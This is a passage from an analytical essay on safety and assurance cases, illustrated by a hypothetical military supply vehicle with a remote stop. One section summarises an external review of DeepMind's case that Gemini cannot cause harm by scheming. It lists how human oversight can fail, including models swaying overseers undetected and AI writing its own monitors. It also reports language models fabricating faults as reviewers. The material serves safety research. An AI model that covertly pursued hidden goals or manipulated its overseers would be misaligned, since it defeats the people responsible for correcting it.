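Feakins and colleagues see the same habit in safety cases for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Developers train a model, test it, and then argue that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and that tests are only one step in showing this. Starting the argument early also makes faults easier to correct. If the supply vehicle's developer begins it before anyone has designed the operator's display, a reviewer can remove the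 plan view in one meeting.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and argues that AI developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. This makes sense if the writing takes up most of a small safety team's time. But evidence can be impressive and still irrelevant, such as the operators' response rate to symbols on the plan, and writing an argument makes the writer ask what each figure supports.

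Defenders of assurance cases mostly respond to Leveson's criticism by proposing explicit defeaters and independent reviewers, both of which make someone responsible for finding faults. The Nimrod safety case shows that independence isn't enough, because the independent adviser hadn't read the reports. Researchers could measure whether using defeaters and independent reviewers uncovers more faults.

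### What researchers have measured

NASA funded one of the broadest studies, published in 2017. David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill spent a year asking what it would mean for assurance cases to "work". They surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and grouped their findings under seven claimed benefits, with evidence for and against each. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who found the cases useful for explaining safety arguments to people from other disciplines but complained of poor tools and a shortage of experienced staff.

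These studies are good evidence of what practitioners believe, but they can't show whether projects with assurance cases have fewer accidents, because neither compared such projects with others. That comparison would be difficult because accidents are rare and projects with assurance cases often have stricter regulators and bigger budgets.

An experiment with planted faults would be easier. Researchers could take the supply vehicle's evidence and remove, say, the calculation that adds up the delays. Half the reviewers would get the rest as a structured argument and half as a folder of reports, and the researchers would count how many in each group noticed the gap.

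Work on defeaters has concentrated on classifying and recording them. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched publications from 2004 to 2024, in a project that NASA funded. Many contained part of an assurance case but no defeaters at all. The search, together with their own work on small drones, yielded six safety arguments from ten papers. Two of the researchers independently coded the defeaters in them, and the team settled on seven categories:

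- faulty logic
- problems in the operating context
- invalid evidence
- bad requirements
- weaknesses in the system's structure
- deliberate attack
- uncertainty

The list could help a reviewer who has run out of ideas. One logical fault it includes is treating a necessary condition as sufficient, as in the claim that a drone is safe because it has a collision avoidance system. Claiming that a vehicle is safe because it has a stop button is the same mistake. But human error is only a single entry under operating context, alongside configuration mistakes and bad weather. A reviewer working down the list might write "unless the operator makes a mistake" and move on, although the override argument needs separate defeaters for noticing, deciding and pressing the button. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that fixed categories can limit creativity, and they leave user testing for later.

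*Defeater Cards* aims to prevent such vague entries. Gohar and co-authors found several defeaters in the literature that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". They drew 16 criteria for good records from 46 papers, designed the form described earlier, and filled it in for a drone and for a molecular device that might deliver drugs. Doing so exposed assumptions that the original arguments had left unstated. This too was a demonstration by the form's designers, with no user study.

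A complete card can still leave questions open. The drone card gives two figures for delayed avoidance manoeuvres, two of eight test flights and 15% of 100 test missions, without explaining how they relate. *Defeater Cards* also warns of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. For example, forty completed cards about cracked buttons and flat batteries would make the supply vehicle's case look well tested, even if none covered the risk that the operator was asleep.

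### Language models as reviewers

Finding defeaters takes skilled people a lot of time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. Gohar and colleagues describe the results as promising but limited, because the models cover only some types of defeater and sometimes produce fabricated content. The paper does not report error rates.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) review four whole published assurance cases. Each model reviewed each case on four criteria, with three styles of prompt and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews. An assessor then scored the reviews.

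DeepSeek-R1 correctly noticed that one case, for a medical infusion pump, offered no evidence for its claim about preventing overdoses. Gemini reported the same gap but added a false one. Two claims in the diagram had the same label, and Gemini reported that both lacked evidence, although one had it. The models usually found at least half of the duplicate labels. They were much less consistent at finding claims marked as undeveloped, and sometimes found none, although an ordinary program could find every one by searching the file for the marker. An undeveloped claim is roughly equivalent to an open hazard in the Nimrod's log.

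The models also disagreed with one another. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their twelve values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine were negative. These values may overstate the disagreement, because kappa can be low when all the raters use a narrow part of the scale, and these models' average ratings all fell between 2.5 and 3.75. Even so, a developer who got a verdict from one model would have had little reason to expect the same verdict from another.

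More capable models released since these experiments would probably do better. But Yu and colleagues also found that the models wrongly criticised parts of the cases because they hadn't seen the documents that the diagrams referred to, and a better model wouldn't solve that by itself. The reviewer of the supply vehicle discovered the plan view by reading the display's design, and a model given only the argument would lack that information. The study also didn't measure how many real faults the models missed, which would require a list of all the faults in each case.

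If models both write and review assurance cases, the finished document no longer shows that anyone understands the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that whoever decides on deployment should show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They devised tests for this but haven't yet tried them on anyone. Before the commander accepts the case for the supply vehicle, an examiner could ask what the vehicle does if the video freezes while the radio link still works, and the commander shouldn't sign without being able to answer.

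### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. According to the safety case, a model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as the most capable humans to cause such harm. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked these abilities.

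The claim about stealth depends on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary workplace oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to cause such harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers, led by Stephen Barrett, examined this reasoning. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, and together they spent roughly four person-months.

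The reviewers wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case doesn't justify its conclusion. One criticises the tests, another criticises the lack of evidence about the organisation, and the third gives five objections to the reliance on human oversight.

DeepMind's safety case didn't specify who reviews the model's work, who can approve or stop it, how long an intervention takes, or what kill switch exists, so the reviewers couldn't test the oversight. The supply vehicle's top claim was also untestable at first.

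The reviewers also found no real evidence that oversight prevents humans from causing severe harm. DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples", but the text offered only a short paragraph. As counterexamples, the reviewers cited a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a 2012 error at the trading firm Knight Capital, which sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past ordinary controls without any stealth.

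The comparison with employees is also weak. A model can work faster than any person and produce more than people can realistically check. Its copies share the same weights, so they can all make the same mistake at once. And a model that is superhuman in a narrow field such as programming may produce work that its reviewers don't understand.

The remaining two grounds concern oversight in practice. Companies have commercial reasons to relax it, and people trust a system more the longer it goes without trouble. The people who still oversee the system are subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure, and may not know what it has access to. A model may also influence them directly. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected between 35% and 56% of the time. The reviewers add that if AI helps to write the monitoring software that later oversees it,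 the oversight is no longer an independent safeguard.

These objections show that the safety case doesn't support its claim about oversight, but they don't show that Gemini was dangerous, and the reviewers are careful not to say so. DeepMind had itself listed several of the same doubts without resolving them. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard. Some of their complaints are about breaking the rules of a particular notation, which matters less than the missing description of who can stop what.

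The review is a limited test of the method because the same six people read the case informally and then analysed it with Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped to create. Six experts with four months of working time would probably have found many of these problems in any format.

Most of the counter-case on oversight applies to a military override. An army that relies on a remote stop has to specify its roles, authority and timing. It may also face failures shared across a fleet, and commanders who gradually assign each operator more vehicles because nothing has gone wrong. The part about scheming doesn't apply to the supply vehicle's network, which marks objects in images and cannot persuade an operator of anything. That part would matter if the army put an agent built on a language model in charge of planning deliveries.

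Armed forces have some advantages over a software company, because military roles and the authority to give orders are usually explicit. But their enemies will attack the oversight, and they have much less time to use it. The vehicle's operator has 3.3 seconds, compared with the day a manager can take to review a piece of code.

DeepMind had also published its case, so outsiders could review it, whereas an army will classify much of its own. The reviewers suggest giving trusted outsiders controlled access to confidential evidence. For the supply vehicle, those outsiders could be engineers with security clearances who don't work for the manufacturer or for the unit that wants the vehicle.

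### One number for a whole argument

Someone who has to accept or reject an assurance case may want to know how confident to be in it, preferably as a percentage. This confidence is different from the system's reliability. For example, a case might claim that the operator stops the vehicle for 99 of every 100 people the network misses, which describes how reliable the operator and vehicle are. Someone who is 95% confident in that claim has judged the whole argument for it, including whether the trials resembled real shifts.

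*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* tried two ways of calculating such a figure on a fragment of an argument about cyberattacks. The fragment's main claim is that a company can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. The claim rests on three deadlines: one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to switch the system off. With the supporting side claims, the fragment has seven components, and each needs a probability.

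One method multiplies the probabilities, which assumes that the components are independent. The other adds up the doubts (the amounts by which the probabilities fall short of 1) and subtracts the total from 1, giving a lower limit that holds even if the components depend on one another. The researchers made up the values 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8 for illustration. Multiplying them gives a confidence of 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, and subtracting that from 1 gives −0.5, so the second method sets the lower limit at zero.

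To reach 95% confidence in the main claim, each component would need about 99.3% by either method:

0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927 and 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929

This was only a small part of an argument, so a full case would need even higher confidence levels. A claim that operators will still be alert next winter seems hard to support with 99.3% confidence.

Multiplying confidence scores can also give a more careful argument a lower score. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that operators notice people. A colleague looks more closely, divides the claim into day, dusk and night, and is 97% sure of each. Multiplying the three scores gives 91%. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors correct for this by hand, but the result then depends on the size of the correction they choose.

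Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments and found, by altering the inventors' own examples, that all 12 could produce implausible results. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, they point out that the inventors usually offer one example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study.

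Supporters can reply that rough numbers are still useful for comparing doubts. In the cyberattack fragment, refuting a doubt about detection would raise the product from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting one about switching the system off would raise it only to 0.20, which is a reason to investigate detection first. The researchers also found that producing the estimates improved the argument. Barrett's team likewise found that weighing the evidence in DeepMind's case made them examine it more closely, but the results weren't directly useful, and they reported their judgements in words such as "weak" and "moderate".

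The researchers who studied the cyberattack fragment also propose having language models play a panel of experts to make the input probabilities more reproducible. Even if the panel gave the same probabilities every time, they could still be wrong.

In an assurance case for an override, the most defensible approach is probably to include numbers in the claims about things that can be measured, such as brake delays, radio losses and operators' success rates, and to describe the doubts that nobody can measure in words, in the list of residual doubts. A single figure for the whole case would mix the two, and a commander who read "94%" couldn't tell whether the remaining 6% reflected doubt about a relay or about the operator falling asleep.

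### Keeping the case valid in service

A safety case should last from the start of development until the system's retirement, as Feakins and colleagues stress. In practice, cases are often not updated after approval, even though the system changes. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that every case state how long it is valid and what observed behaviour would invalidate it. DeepMind was working to make its models more capable, which would eventually undermine any argument that relied on what the models could not do. Progress can also undermine the override argument, because as a vehicle makes fewer mistakes, its operator has less reason to watch it.

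*Defeater Cards* includes a space for the events that should reopen a doubt. For the supply vehicle, the main triggers might be these:

| Trigger | Evidence to check again |
|---|---|
| Any change to the network, display or radio software | Which people the network misses, and whether the operator can see them |
| New delivery hours, roads, uniforms or cargo | Miss rates, radio coverage and safe stopping places |
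| More vehicles per operator, longer shifts or new staff | Operator trials |
| A collision, a failed stop or a successful emergency stop | The links that failed or nearly failed |
| More misses in service than the case predicts | The network's claimed miss rate |

A successful stop belongs in the table because it may be the first sign of a fault, as it was on the Lion Air 737 MAX the day before the aircraft crashed.

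The first trigger works only if the army knows which software each vehicle is running. Each morning, the vehicle could check that its software matches the version named in the safety case, and start only if it does.

The last trigger needs a numerical threshold. At 50 people a day and one miss per 1,000, a vehicle's network should miss about 4.5 people every three months. If the army orders a review whenever there are ten or more misses in that time, chance alone will trigger one only about once in 15 years. But if the true miss rate doubles, there is only a 41% chance of a review in any given three months. Lowering the threshold to eight raises that to 68%, but also leads to a needless review about every three years. The lower threshold seems better, since a needless review does much less harm than an accident.

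The army also has to decide what happens to the vehicles during a review. In the cyberattack example, the company revises its safety case before it switches the system off, so the AI could stay in use for a week after a new type of attack appears. A supply vehicle would meet about 350 people in that week. If the trigger is a failed stop, the army should halt the vehicles before the engineers revise the argument. For a lesser trigger, such as a new uniform, slowing the vehicles down may be enough until someone has tested the network on it.

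No list of triggers will be complete, and *Defeater Cards* notes that monitoring systems that rely on preset triggers can miss changes in context. The problem is worse because soldiers change posts every few years and take their knowledge of the old doubts with them. The case therefore also needs an expiry date, perhaps a year after each approval, even if nothing seems to have changed. If nobody has renewed it by then, the vehicles should stay parked.
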